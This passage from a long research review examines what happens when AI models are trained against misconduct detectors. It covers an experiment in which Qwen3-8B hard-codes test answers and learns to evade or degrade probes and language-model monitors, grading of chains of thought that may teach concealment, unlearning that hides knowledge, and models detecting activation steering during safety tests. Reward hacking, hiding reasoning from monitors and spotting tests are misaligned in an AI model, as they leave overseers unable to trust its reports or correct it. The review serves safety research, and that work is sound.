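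How useful the detector still is depends on why it missed the ten misbehaving variants. If misses are random, perhaps because the result depends on which test prompts the company used, recall on those ten is still 90%, and a second screening with new prompts would leave about one. If being missed is a stable trait, for example because the ten variants represent deception along a direction the probe does not measure, recall on them is near zero and repeating the screening would find almost none of them.

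Real misses probably fall somewhere between. Suppose the detector always catches 80 of the misbehaving variants and has an even chance of catching each of the other 20. Its average recall is again 90%, but all ten survivors come from the harder group, so its recall on them is only 50%. In general,

recall on the survivors = r̄ − Var(r)/(1 − r̄)

where r̄ is the average recall and Var(r) is the variance in how likely the detector is to catch each misbehaving variant. In this case the variance is 0.04, which gives 0.9 − 0.04/0.1 = 0.5. A recall figure from before the screening therefore overstates how well the detector will work afterwards, unless all the misbehaving variants are equally easy to catch.

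A company could get some idea of whether its detector's misses are random or come from a stable trait of the variants by screening every variant twice before discarding any. Ignoring false alarms, the detector would flag about 81 variants both times and 18 only once if misses were random, but the same 90 each time if they came from a stable trait. The second screening would give no information about misbehaviour that neither set of prompts brings out.

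In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott argues for discarding models that fail an alignment test. In his example, only 10% of a company's ideas for training a model produce an aligned one, meaning one that tries to do what its developers intend. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the company tries ideas at random and keeps the first model that passes, the chance that the model is aligned is 50%. If the company instead penalises failing the test during training, MacDermott expects the chance to stay at about 10%, because a misaligned model that fails needs only a small change in its weights to pass. He admits that this second figure is a judgement, since nobody can be sure what path the training would take.

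He compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence. Bob uses the same test, but his candidates can adapt to it because he puts up a poster that gives the sentence and says he is waiting on the next corner. The first passer-by looks up the translation on ChatGPT and collects the money.

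MacDermott's 50% figure depends on each idea having its own independent chance of working. A commenter objected that either many of the ideas will work, because alignment is easy, or almost none will. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. The average is still 10%, but if none work, the company will keep discarding models until a misaligned one passes. The chance of ending up with an aligned model therefore falls from 50% to about 35%. A long run of failures should make the company more suspicious of the model that finally passes.

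*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, disputes the conclusion that a good test always belongs at the end. By Bayes' rule,

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is aligned start at 1 to 9, and passing the test multiplies them by 9, which makes them even. Training on the test may make it worthless, which lowers the multiplier to 1, but may also produce more aligned models. If the test becomes worthless, the training would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 50% to break even. According to the reply, this kind of gain is possible if a company uses the test early, while the model is too weak to fool it, and if the values the model acquires then persist. There is little evidence for either assumption, but a defender of such training has to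 show that the gain in aligned models makes up for the damage to the test.

Cost is another problem for MacDermott's strategy. With his numbers, a company would discard between four and five models on average before one passed. According to the reply, if each training run cost $10 billion, companies would probably accept only a few failures before giving up.

### Variation, inheritance and repeated selection

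Discarding the models a detector catches becomes more dangerous when later models are built from the ones that pass. As with natural selection, this can make later models harder to catch only if the candidates differ in how likely they are to be caught and those differences carry over. They may not carry over if a company builds its next model from scratch, with new data and new methods.

In practice, companies fine-tune new models from earlier weights, reuse training tasks, and train new models on the outputs of old ones. MacDiarmid and colleagues' result suggests that these outputs can pass a trait to a new model even after someone has filtered them to remove it.

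The natural selection argument against training on detectors is mainly about repetition. The detector removes the misbehaviour it catches. Further training for capabilities produces new misbehaviour, and the detector again removes what it can. After enough rounds, the remaining misbehaviour is the kind that is hardest to detect. In one version of the argument, a robot measures activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in anger, and removes the angriest half of humanity whenever the population passes a million. People become calmer for a while, but evolution eventually produces people who are as angry as before and whose anger arises in some other part of the brain.

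Extending the illustration with 1,000 variants shows how much the outcome depends on whether variants inherit misbehaviour that the detector can't catch. Suppose that in every round, new training makes 10% of the well-behaved variants misbehave, the company discards whatever the detector flags, and the remaining variants become the starting point for the next round. If misses are random, the misbehaving share settles at about 1.2%. If instead the detector never catches a tenth of the new misbehaviour, and variants pass that tenth on, the share reaches 17% after ten rounds and 45% after twenty. Misbehaviour isn't rewarded in either case. The hidden kind accumulates because nothing removes it, while training keeps making well-behaved variants misbehave.

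The second case assumes that hidden misbehaviour never goes away by itself and that nobody has another way to find it. A second detector with different blind spots or an occasional fresh start would slow the build-up. But a company whose alarm rate had stayed low for twenty versions could not tell from that rate which case it was in.

### How much pressure an alarm can apply

Rejecting a single version applies very little selection pressure. Choosing one of N versions supplies at most log₂ N bits of information, where each bit halves the possibilities, and makes any trait at most N times as likely as in a version picked at random. If one training run in a million would produce a model whose deception escapes the probe, choosing from 16 models the one that triggers the probe least raises the chance of getting such a model to at most 16 in a million.

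A reward provides much more information because it responds to every episode. If a detector flags 1% of episodes, each result provides about 0.08 bits on average, and a million results provide about 81,000 bits.

| How the company uses the alarms | Most information they can supply |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two versions | 1 bit |
| Choosing the quietest of 16 versions | 4 bits |
| Twenty rounds of revision, each choosing the quietest of four | 40 bits |
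| Penalising flagged episodes over a run of one million | About 81,000 bits |

These are upper limits, and training wastes most of the information in a reward. But a reward can also build up a rare behaviour in small steps, which is another advantage over choosing between finished models. A behaviour that occurs in one episode in 100,000 will occur about ten times in the first million. If it gets more reward than the alternatives, training makes it slightly more common each time, and the more common it becomes, the faster it can grow. Choosing between finished models is limited to the behaviours their training happened to produce.

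Even very rare penalties might change what a model writes in its chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* considers how OpenAI's accidental grading of chains of thought could have affected GPT-5.4 Thinking. The affected grader scored 1.5% of that model's training episodes. Suppose the model mentioned a misaligned goal in one chain of thought in a thousand, and the grader marked it down whenever it read such a mention. The model might learn to leave those goals out without otherwise changing its reasoning, so an overall measure of monitorability would not change.

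This would affect 1.5 episodes in 100,000; the review gives 1.5 in 10,000 because of a multiplication error. A run of ten million episodes would still contain 150 such penalties, all pushing in the same direction. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer accepts that they may have read enough of the transcripts to rule it out.

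### From a penalty to a rollback

In the discussion under Hubinger's post, one reader suggested a safer response than training on an alarm. If a detector that reads a model's internals finds misalignment, the company should roll the model back to an earlier state, as a fictional AI company does in one ending of the forecast *AI 2027*. Another commenter, who had earlier questioned Hubinger's optimism about reading models' thoughts, replied that a rollback is also a way of training on the detector. The commenter described a spectrum of uses, each of which puts less pressure on the model to hide its thinking than the one before:

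1. Make the rate at which the detector fires a term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises.
2. Keep the detector out of training but "hill climb" on it, which means trying changes to the training and keeping those that lower the alarm rate.
3. When the detector fires, work out what went wrong inside the model and change the training to fix it.
4. When the detector fires, call for a worldwide halt to AI development and try a different kind of AI years later, repeating this until the detector stays quiet.

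The order seems generally right, but the pressure from hill climbing varies widely. A developer who tries three changes in a year applies almost no pressure. An automated system that tests 10,000 training recipes overnight, then builds new ones from those that trigger the detector least, is much closer to the first item on the list. Filtering data also belongs near the top, since the detector is used to decide whether to keep each example.

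Investigation differs from the rest because a good repair works whether or not the detector would have caught each case. For example, repairing broken tasks, as Goodfire suggests, removes the reason to cheat, whether subtly or openly. But developers are seldom certain of the cause. If they try five repairs and keep the one after which the alarms stop, they are hill climbing again, and may have kept a repair that only hid the misbehaviour from the detector. They need a held-out detector to check whether the misbehaviour has stopped.

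A rollback discards the weights in which the misbehaviour developed, so later models can't inherit it through those weights. The training data, tasks and methods stay the same unless the company changes them too. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* says that the chance of getting an aligned model on the next attempt depends on how far back the company goes and how much it has learned about the cause. If the company goes back one week and repeats the same training with a different random seed, it is drawing again from the same distribution, much as in MacDermott's example. If that training almost never produces an aligned model, the detector will keep firing until the company either stops or releases a misaligned model that the detector happened to miss.

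Commercial pressure could also lead a company to retrain a model on the behaviour it caught, rather than only roll the model back. Another participant in the discussion of Hubinger's post imagined a company catching its model trying to copy its own weights to an outside computer. After months of panic, the company would retrain the model as best it could using that example, pay for more outside audits, add restrictions and deploy the model again. It might then have to repeat the process. None of this has to involve a penalty in the reward, but the detector's blind spots matter more with each repetition.

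The commenter who described the spectrum would build many techniques for reading a model's internals and spread them across it, training on almost none of them, hill climbing on some, and reserving the best for raising the alarm if alignment was failing. They also saw no point in building such a technique "if you aren't going to take actions on the basis of it". A detector that never influenced any decision would indeed be useless, even though it would stay uncorrupted. Dividing the techniques between these uses is sensible as long as they have different blind spots.

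*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* instead distinguishes alarms by the kind of misbehaviour they detect. It treats training away sloppy work and reward hacking as more acceptable than training away scheming, and argues that a company that catches a model scheming should probably not deploy it. One critic objected that routine training against mundane faults might itself deprive developers of evidence of scheming, because years of it could teach a model to keep anything incriminating out of its reasoning before it ever schemed.

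### Training on the detector last

If the danger lies in repetition, perhaps a company could safely train on its detectors once. This is why the proposal mentioned earlier would allow such training only if no capability training takes place during or after it. In the robot story, a single cull does make people calmer, because amygdala activity still measures anger accurately when the robot acts on it. The anger can move somewhere else only as people evolve over later generations.

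By the same logic, companies already train models in the wrong order. They often teach a model to be helpful and harmless first, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at difficult tasks. The early training removes the obvious bad behaviour, and the later training can reward any subtle bad behaviour left.

The proposal's weakness is that selection happens repeatedly within a single phase of training. A model trained against a detector makes many attempts, and each update to its weights affects later attempts, so the phase includes both variation and inheritance. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments with lie detectors, one phase of reinforcement learning, with no capabilities training afterwards, was enough to produce a model that lied 93% of the time in ways the probe mostly missed.

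A defender could fairly object that an undetected lie earned a higher reward than the truth in that experiment, which the condition is meant to prevent. Without a competing reward, hidden misbehaviour and good conduct score equally well, so the reward favours neither. The model will tend towards whichever is easier to reach from where it starts, which on MacDermott's assumption is hidden misbehaviour. So the condition removes an incentive to hide, but it doesn't make the detector trustworthy when it flags nothing. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists the effect of training order among the questions that still need experiments.

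The condition would also be hard for a company to keep. It would have to build its next model from the copy it saved before training on the detectors, and keep the deployed version's outputs out of the new training data. Otherwise, capability training would resume on models already shaped by training on the detectors.

The proposal is more promising for high-stakes work, such as having AI systems do alignment research, where a company could run both copies side by side. The untouched copy would be as readable as before, so its detectors could still warn of misbehaviour. The trained copy would probably be somewhat less inclined to cause harm and might interfere with the other's plans. This works only if the company shuts down both copies when it catches the untouched one misbehaving, and even the person who proposed it doubted that a company would.

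### Models that learn while deployed

All of this assumes that training stops before deployment begins. A model that kept learning from its users would have no final phase of training, and alarms during deployment could change its weights within hours. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reported in January 2026 that frontier models did not yet learn this way at scale, so for now this possibility is hypothetical. Today's products can look up notes from earlier conversations, but this doesn't change their weights. Developers have a strong incentive to build models that keep learning, because users want a coding assistant that remembers a correction instead of repeating the same mistake.

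The Initiative's example is an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, which updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. When CodeBot refuses a request, some users reply that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. CodeBot gradually learns that people who push back are usually legitimate, and it refuses less often. After six months, without any attack, its behaviour no longer matches the original safety evaluation.

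A misuse detector could affect a model that learns from users' reactions, without any decision by the company. Users are likely to be annoyed when the detector blocks a reply, so the model will come to avoid replies that get blocked. It might do this by declining harmful requests, or by learning to phrase the same help in a way that doesn't trigger the block. The detector would then be part of the reward, and every conversation would be a training episode.

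Continuous testing has a similar drawback, since a model that learns from its tests may learn to pass them. The Initiative therefore hopes to check the model's internal structure. If researchers had identified, say, the 50 features that implement refusal, a company could check those features after every batch of updates and might catch the decay before it showed in the model's behaviour. The tools for this do not exist yet. The Initiative also suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again if it exceeds the limit.

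These checks are safest when a failure leads to an investigation. It would be easier to just undo any update that fails. A company that did this after each of 10,000 updates would be applying selection to the same model 10,000 times, with each update building on the ones that had passed. An update that weakened refusal without disturbing the 50 features would pass every time.

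## Whether training against one detector weakens the others

A company that wants to train against detectors and still check the result could train against some and hold others back for the check, following the test-set argument. This works only if the held-out detectors stay about as accurate as they were before the training. Researchers call it feedback spillover when training against one detector changes how well another works.

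*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* had already given reason to expect that training against a detector that reads a model's outputs could also affect the model's written reasoning. In July 2026 Aether Research, an AI safety group, published an experiment that tested for similar spillover between detectors that seem to have less in common, including probes and language models that read code.

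Training against one of two detectors could ruin both, even if they now miss quite different kinds of cheating. Aether measured only the effect of training, but its researchers suspect that detectors that miss the same things may also tend to fail together.

### Six detectors and a task that rewards cheating

Aether trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, on short programming problems. Most of the set-up came from *The Obfuscation Atlas*. A program earned the task reward if it passed a public test, so the model could earn it by hard-coding the expected answer instead of solving the problem. Models that stayed honest never scored much above 60% on the task, which made hard-coding the easier way to earn the reward.

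The researchers then subtracted a penalty that depended on one detector:

reward = R − λP

R is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. P is the detector's suspicion score, scaled from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Many runs used λ = 1. Because the researchers wanted to see hacking, they also tried λ = 0.5 and a schedule that raised λ from 0 to 1 over the run. A separate small penalty for long answers gave hard-coding a slight extra advantage.

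If we ignore that charge and assume that honest programs get suspicion scores near zero, honest work earns an average reward of about 0.6. At λ = 1, a hard-coded answer with a suspicion score of 0.95 earns 0.05, and hard-coding earns more than honest work only if its score is below 0.4. At λ = 0.5, it earns more with any score below 0.8. At the start of the rising schedule, almost every hard-coded answer earns more than honest work.

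Four of the six detectors were language-model monitors, which read the model's text and rated its suspiciousness from 0 to 10. The two weaker monitors used Anthropic's Haiku 3, which had an AUROC of 0.9 on example hacks, and the two stronger ones used DeepSeek's chat model, which had an AUROC of 0.99. In each pair, one monitor read only the output and the other also read the chain of thought. The remaining two detectors were linear probes. The researchers fitted one to honest and hard-coded solutions that people had written for these same problems. The other was a deception probe fitted without such examples.

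In each run the researchers trained against one detector and measured what happened to all six. They also did control runs with no penalty.

### Evaded detectors and degraded detectors

Aether calls a detector evaded if the model's hacks score lower than they used to, so that fewer exceed a threshold chosen before training. A degraded detector no longer separates hacks from honest answers as well as it did, wherever the threshold is set. Either can happen without the other.

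The invented figures below show the difference for a detector that scores answers from 0 to 10. The threshold is 6, and scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| | Average score of hacks | Average score of honest answers | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 4 | 98% | 2% |
| Evaded but not degraded | 5 | 1 | 16% | 0% |
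| Degraded but not evaded | 8 | 7 | 98% | 84% |

A developer can restore the evaded detector's original rates by lowering its threshold to 3, but no threshold restores the degraded detector's original rates. If the developer raises the degraded detector's threshold until it flags only 2% of honest answers, it catches 16% of hacks.

To measure degradation, Aether used d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a quantity from signal detection theory. It is the distance between the two average scores, counted in standard deviations:

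d′ = (μ_hack − μ_honest) / σ

Here μ_hack and μ_honest are the average scores and σ is the standard deviation within each group. If the two groups' standard deviations differ, σ is usually the square root of their average variance. In the table, d′ is 4 before training, still 4 after evasion, and 1 after degradation.

There is a simple link to AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Suppose both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. The difference between the two scores then has an average of μ_hack − μ_honest and a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The chance that this difference is positive is

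AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A d′ of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss.

### One run in detail

In one run, Aether trained the model against the weak monitor that read both the chain of thought and the output. A held-out strong monitor read the same material, and its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25. The formula AUROC = Φ(d′/√2) converts these values to 0.996 and about 0.81 (Aether gives 0.810). The strong monitor therefore misranked about one in 250 pairs of positive and negative examples before training, and nearly one in five after it.

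The damage is worse than the AUROC suggests for a company that can tolerate few false alarms. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal spread and the threshold flags 1% of honest answers, recall is Φ(d′ − 2.33). Recall would fall from 92% to 14%, even if the company reset the threshold after training to keep false alarms at 1%.

The other detectors did worse, in different ways. The average score that the weak monitors gave to hacks fell to zero, so the model had both evaded and degraded them. The strong monitors kept giving hacks high scores, but their scores for honest answers rose because the model's honest answers had come to resemble its hacks. Both probes ended up giving high scores to nearly everything, and their d′ fell to about zero.

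A weak monitor that scores every hack at zero would falsely reassure a developer, which is the outcome critics of training on detectors fear most. A probe that suddenly flags nearly every answer can't sort good answers from bad, but it does show that something has changed. The developer would then have to decide whether the model had become much worse or the probe had stopped working, and in this run both were partly true.

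### Results across the runs

Aether's averages come from runs in which the model hacked in more than 10% of its answers at some point. They show what happens to detectors when a model learns to cheat, but don't measure how often that happens.

The strong monitors were hard to evade. Models trained against them seldom found hacks with low scores, and attempted many hacks only when the penalty was very small. Training against a strong monitor even seemed to make most of the other detectors better at telling hacks from honest answers. On this evidence, a company with a good enough monitor could train against it and end up with better held-out detectors.

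Results were worse with weak monitors. A model that learned to evade one version of a weak monitor usually evaded the other version too, which is unsurprising because both used the same language model. But training against weak monitors also seemed to degrade the probes, and hacks scored somewhat lower on them after training against language-model monitors.

Spillover in the other direction may have been larger. Training against a probe degraded all the language-model monitors quite strongly, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe, but the error bars are wide enough that the comparison could be wrong. In some cases the detector used in the reward also degraded less than detectors left out of it, and the researchers don't know why.

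Most detectors also got slightly worse in the control runs, where no detector contributed to the reward. Aether attributes this to changes in the model's writing as it hacked more, and subtracted the effect before comparing the other runs. Even a company that follows the rule against training on detectors would therefore have to retest them after training, because they may have become less accurate.

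Aether also estimated how much one detector's average score for hacks fell when training lowered another's. If the first detector's average falls by 0.10 and the second's by 0.011, the slope between them is 0.11. When the strong monitors' scores fell, the weak monitors' scores fell by about as much or more, a slope of about 1 or higher. The strong monitors' scores fell only slightly, often from 1.0 to 0.9, so any prediction about a model that thoroughly evades a strong monitor extrapolates far beyond the data. If the relationship holds that far, a model that can evade the best detector would probably evade most of the others too.

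The detectors' scores for hacks tended to move together more than their d′ values did. If this pattern is real, spillover will more often produce an evaded detector than a degraded one, and resetting the threshold after training would recover much of the lost performance. But to choose a new threshold, the developer needs examples from the trained model that are known to be honest or dishonest. These are easy to get for hard-coded programs, because anyone can inspect the code. Developers usually need a detector for deception about a model's aims because they lack such examples.

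All these results come from a few dozen runs of one small model in one environment. The researchers advise against putting much confidence in any single correlation and are not sure that d′ is the best measure. They are considering a more practical measure, the share of runs in which a held-out detector, used at the end of training, would fail to catch a model that hacks.

### Changed text, not disguised activations

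To score an answer with one of Aether's probes, the researchers ran the answer's text through a frozen copy of the original Qwen3-8B, added a follow-up question about whether the model had been reward hacking, and applied the probe to the copy's activations. They never applied the probes to the model being trained, so a probe could lose accuracy only because that model was writing different text.

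So the experiment's design could not have detected a model learning to disguise its activations, or to represent deception along a direction that the probe doesn't measure, though both may be possible.

The design also makes the probes and the language-model monitors more alike than they appear. A probe on a frozen copy responds to how the original model represents finished text, and has no access to the computation that led the trained model to write it. A monitor that reads the answer also lacks that access, so it is not very surprising that text which misleads one can mislead the other.

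A probe on the trained model's own activations might keep working after the text stopped revealing the hacks, because the model's plan to hard-code an answer could still be present in its activations. In that respect it would be a more independent check. But it might also fail sooner, since training can change the representations that the probe relies on. Goodfire reported that its reward probes still worked when they read the trained model, though that model had little to gain from evading them. Aether mentions reading the trained model, or refitting the probes during training, as possible extensions of its work.

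### Choosing and checking a held-out detector

Aether expects that companies will often be fine if they train against language-model monitors and test with probes, or the reverse. But its researchers could not have predicted whether probes and monitors would weaken or strengthen one another. They therefore recommend that a company rely on a held-out detector only if it has evidence, or a good theoretical argument, that the detector will still work after the training.

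A company could collect that evidence much as Aether did. It would choose a task where it can recognise cheating without a detector, train against the detectors it plans to use, and compare the change in each held-out detector's d′ with the change in a control run. The results would be weaker evidence about misconduct that nobody can check. There are far too many pairs of detectors to test them all, so Aether hopes to find general rules for which ones fail together.

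One such rule might concern a detector's strength. Joshua Clymer, whose proposals helped to inspire the project, has suggested that a few steps of training can make a detector only slightly less effective. If the detector starts out strong, it will still catch and penalise slightly subtler misbehaviour, so training cannot gradually lead the model to misbehaviour that earns more reward than honest work. For example, under Aether's reward with λ = 1, a model that lowers its hacks' suspicion score from 0.95 to 0.90 raises their reward from 0.05 to 0.10, but honest work still earns about 0.6. Training will keep favouring honesty unless the model produces a hack with a suspicion score below 0.4. A weak detector gives some hacks low scores from the start, so training can reinforce them.

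This is an argument for training against the best detector available, which conflicts with the usual advice to save the best one for testing. Aether's data can't show which approach is better, because both of its strong monitors used the same language model.

The detectors that degraded mostly did so gradually, so a company that checks its held-out detectors several times during a run is more likely to notice the decline than one that waits until the end. But if it stops or changes the run whenever a held-out detector fires, it starts to select against that detector as well.

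### Training a model not to express distress

A model's own words can work as a detector. If a model writes that it is desperate, developers learn something about what is driving its behaviour. If they train it never to write such things, they are training against that detector. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that such training may teach a model to conceal what is happening inside it.

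The Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and used its activations on those stories to find a vector for each emotion. The vectors represent concepts that influence the model, and the researchers take no position on whether the model feels anything. When they steered it towards desperation, it cheated more often on programming tasks with impossible requirements. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that during some of this cheating the model's reasoning was calm and methodical, with no visible sign of emotion.

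Sofroniew and colleagues argue that penalising emotional language might remove the language but leave the underlying representations in place. They also worry that a model that learned to hide one thing could become more secretive or dishonest in general, much as narrow training leads to broader misbehaviour in emergent misalignment. If so, training against displays of distress would also weaken detectors for misconduct that has little to do with distress.

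The paper does not test this conjecture. The steering experiment shows that a representation can affect behaviour without any visible sign in the text. But the researchers added the extra desperation themselves, so the experiment gives no evidence that training a model to sound calm would produce the same mismatch between representation and text.

The closest thing to a test had the opposite result. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied Google's Gemma-3-27B-it, which often expresses great distress when users repeatedly tell it that its answers are wrong. In their tests, 35% of its responses scored at least 5 out of 10 for frustration. They trained it with DPO on just 280 pairs, each with a frustrated response and a calm one to the same puzzle. The share fell to 0.3%, and the model did no worse on tests of maths and reasoning.

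The internal signs of negative emotion also fell at every layer the researchers measured. They had not trained against those signs, so this was a held-out check that agreed with the change in the text. Training only the layers from the 40th onward, out of 62, had little effect, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all of them. If the model had only learned to hide its distress in its last layers, we would expect training the late layers to be enough.

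Soligo and colleagues still warn against relying on this fix, because Gemma does not appear capable of strategically masking its internal state and a more capable model might learn to. Gemma's training also didn't reward it for staying distressed in secret, whereas Aether's model had a reason to keep hacking. The result shows that training away an outward sign can also reduce the internal state behind it, but not that this would happen in a model with something to gain from concealment. Both emotion papers, which share an author, William Saunders, recommend shaping a model's emotional tendencies earlier in training rather than suppressing their expression afterwards.

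### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out a cyberattack. Developers usually judge it by the model's score on a test of that knowledge, but a low score can mislead them just as a detector that doesn't fire can.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used WMDP-cyber, a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, to examine publicly available models that had gone through unlearning. They found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

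A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the main figures. Some of the models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, when they had to choose a letter from A to D. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

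A separate Microsoft Research study, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), provides similar evidence. It reports that models which seemed on standard tests to have forgotten specific information could still be made to recall it when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts.

Unlearning is only a partial analogy for training against a misconduct detector. Having knowledge is different from being inclined to misbehave, and unlearning methods train a model to forget a body of text without putting a probe or monitor in the reward. Unlearning still shows that training can greatly improve the usual measurement while leaving much of what it was supposed to measure.

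The same figures also offer some support for held-out tests. In 14 models, the training that lowered the letter scores had not ruined the comparison of probabilities, so the comparison revealed knowledge that the letter scores had missed. In the other nine, unlearning may have removed the knowledge, or it may only have suppressed both measurements. Telling these apart would take a third test that the training had not affected.

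## Whether models can tell that they are being steered

A probe that only reads a model's activations leaves them unchanged, so the model cannot detect the probe from its own computation. Steering changes what later layers compute, and a model might learn to recognise the change.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa list "probing awareness", a model's ability to detect that a classifier is reading its activations, among the things a model might know about its own situation. They cite no evidence that any model has this ability. A model might guess that probes exist from articles in its training data, or from seeing that something cut off its last reply, but not from its activations.

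The question matters most for safety tests. Developers sometimes steer a model to see how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the results would mislead them if the model could tell from the steering that it was being tested.

### How large a trace steering leaves

Activations at a given layer vary from one prompt to the next, even between paraphrases of the same question. Steering is easy to detect if it moves them far in a direction in which they normally vary little. Fonseca Rivera and Africa make this precise by assuming that the ordinary variation follows a multidimensional bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ. The matrix Σ describes how much the activations vary in each direction and how they vary together. Steering shifts the mean by αv and leaves Σ unchanged.

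The best possible detector then computes a single score from the activation h:

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

Subtracting μ removes what the prompt would normally produce. Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, and vᵀ measures how far the remainder points along the steering vector. Write δ for vᵀΣ⁻¹v. Without steering, the score has a mean of 0 and a variance of δ. With steering, the mean is αδ and the variance is still δ. Dividing the gap between the means by the standard deviation, √δ, gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

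SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

This is the same kind of quantity as d′ in Aether's experiment, here for steered and unsteered activations. If both kinds are equally common, the best threshold is halfway between their means, and the detector is correct with probability Φ(SNR/2). That is about 84% for an SNR of 2 and 98% for an SNR of 4.

How easily steering can be detected depends on the steering vector's direction as well as its strength. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the vector was (3, −1). Suppose the first coordinate ordinarily has a standard deviation of 3 and the second a standard deviation of 1, and the two vary independently. At α = 1, δ is 9/9 + 1/1 = 2, so the SNR is 1.4 and the detector is right 76% of the time. The vector (1, −3) is equally long, but its δ is 1/9 + 9/1 = 9.1, so the SNR is 3.0 and the detector is right 93% of the time.

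Small shifts also add up across many dimensions. If steering moves each of 4,000 independent coordinates by a twentieth of its standard deviation, the change in any one coordinate is too small to detect, but the combined signal-to-noise ratio is 3.2.

The formula describes a detector that is given v, μ and Σ. A language model would have to learn to approximate them. Under the bell-curve assumption, the formula gives an upper limit on how well a model could detect steering, and a real model may do much worse.

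### States that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely puts a model into a state that no prompt could produce. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so there are finitely many possible prompts. At a given layer and token position, each prompt produces a single point in a continuous space of activations. Steering moves the activation away from one of these points, and it almost surely does not land exactly on another.

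Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered activation and the ordinary activation from some other prompt as a function of the model's weights. For common network designs this function is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of volume zero. They rule out the first possibility by constructing one set of weights for which the distance isn't zero. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore produce an exact match with probability zero, and earlier work suggests that ordinary training preserves this property.

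The result also covers vectors made by subtracting average activations, because these are analytic functions of the weights. Someone could design a vector to force a match at one token, but the states would almost surely differ at the next token.

In experiments on three small models, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its unaltered activations failed at the first token when the activations were steered. The closest match was usually the original prompt, so steering had not made the activations resemble those of a different prompt.

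None of this shows that a model can report steering. The theorem applies equally to a push of one billionth of the usual strength, which has an SNR close to zero. It rules out an exact match but doesn't establish how close a prompt could come to producing the steered state. It also ignores the rounding in real computers, although a test on a model with heavily rounded weights still found no match. A model has no list of the states that prompts can produce, so to report steering it needs some mechanism that responds to the difference and affects what it writes.

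### Asking Claude about injected thoughts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic looked for such a mechanism in Claude. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey made a vector for "bread", for example, by recording the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activation for other words.

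A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before it named the right concept, because a model that named the concept first could have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never reported detecting one.

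Lindsey tested several simpler explanations for the model's reports. To check whether steering made the model say yes to anything, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the rate of yes answers did not rise. Another possibility was that the model claimed a detection so that it could talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When a revised prompt invited it to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the model still reported 18% of injections. Random vectors had to be much longer than concept vectors to produce any reports, and even then did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

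The 20% figure comes from favourable conditions, because the prompt told Claude what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested the model had recognised what was happening.

Steering can hide another intervention from the model. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into Claude's response, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the word's vector into the activations preceding the word, Claude was more likely to accept it as intentional, sometimes inventing a reason for it.

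### Training models to report steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa showed that brief fine-tuning can make detection much more reliable. They trained seven open models on vectors for 500 concepts, at various strengths. In some examples they injected random noise or nothing, and in others the prompt suggested a concept other than the injected one. They tested the models on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, reported 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts. None of the seven reported an injection in the unsteered tests.

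They also tested whether models that detect steering can resist it. For 150 factual questions, they steered five of the models towards a particular wrong answer.

| Model | Injections reported before training | Injections reported after training | Steered to the wrong answer before training | Steered to the wrong answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
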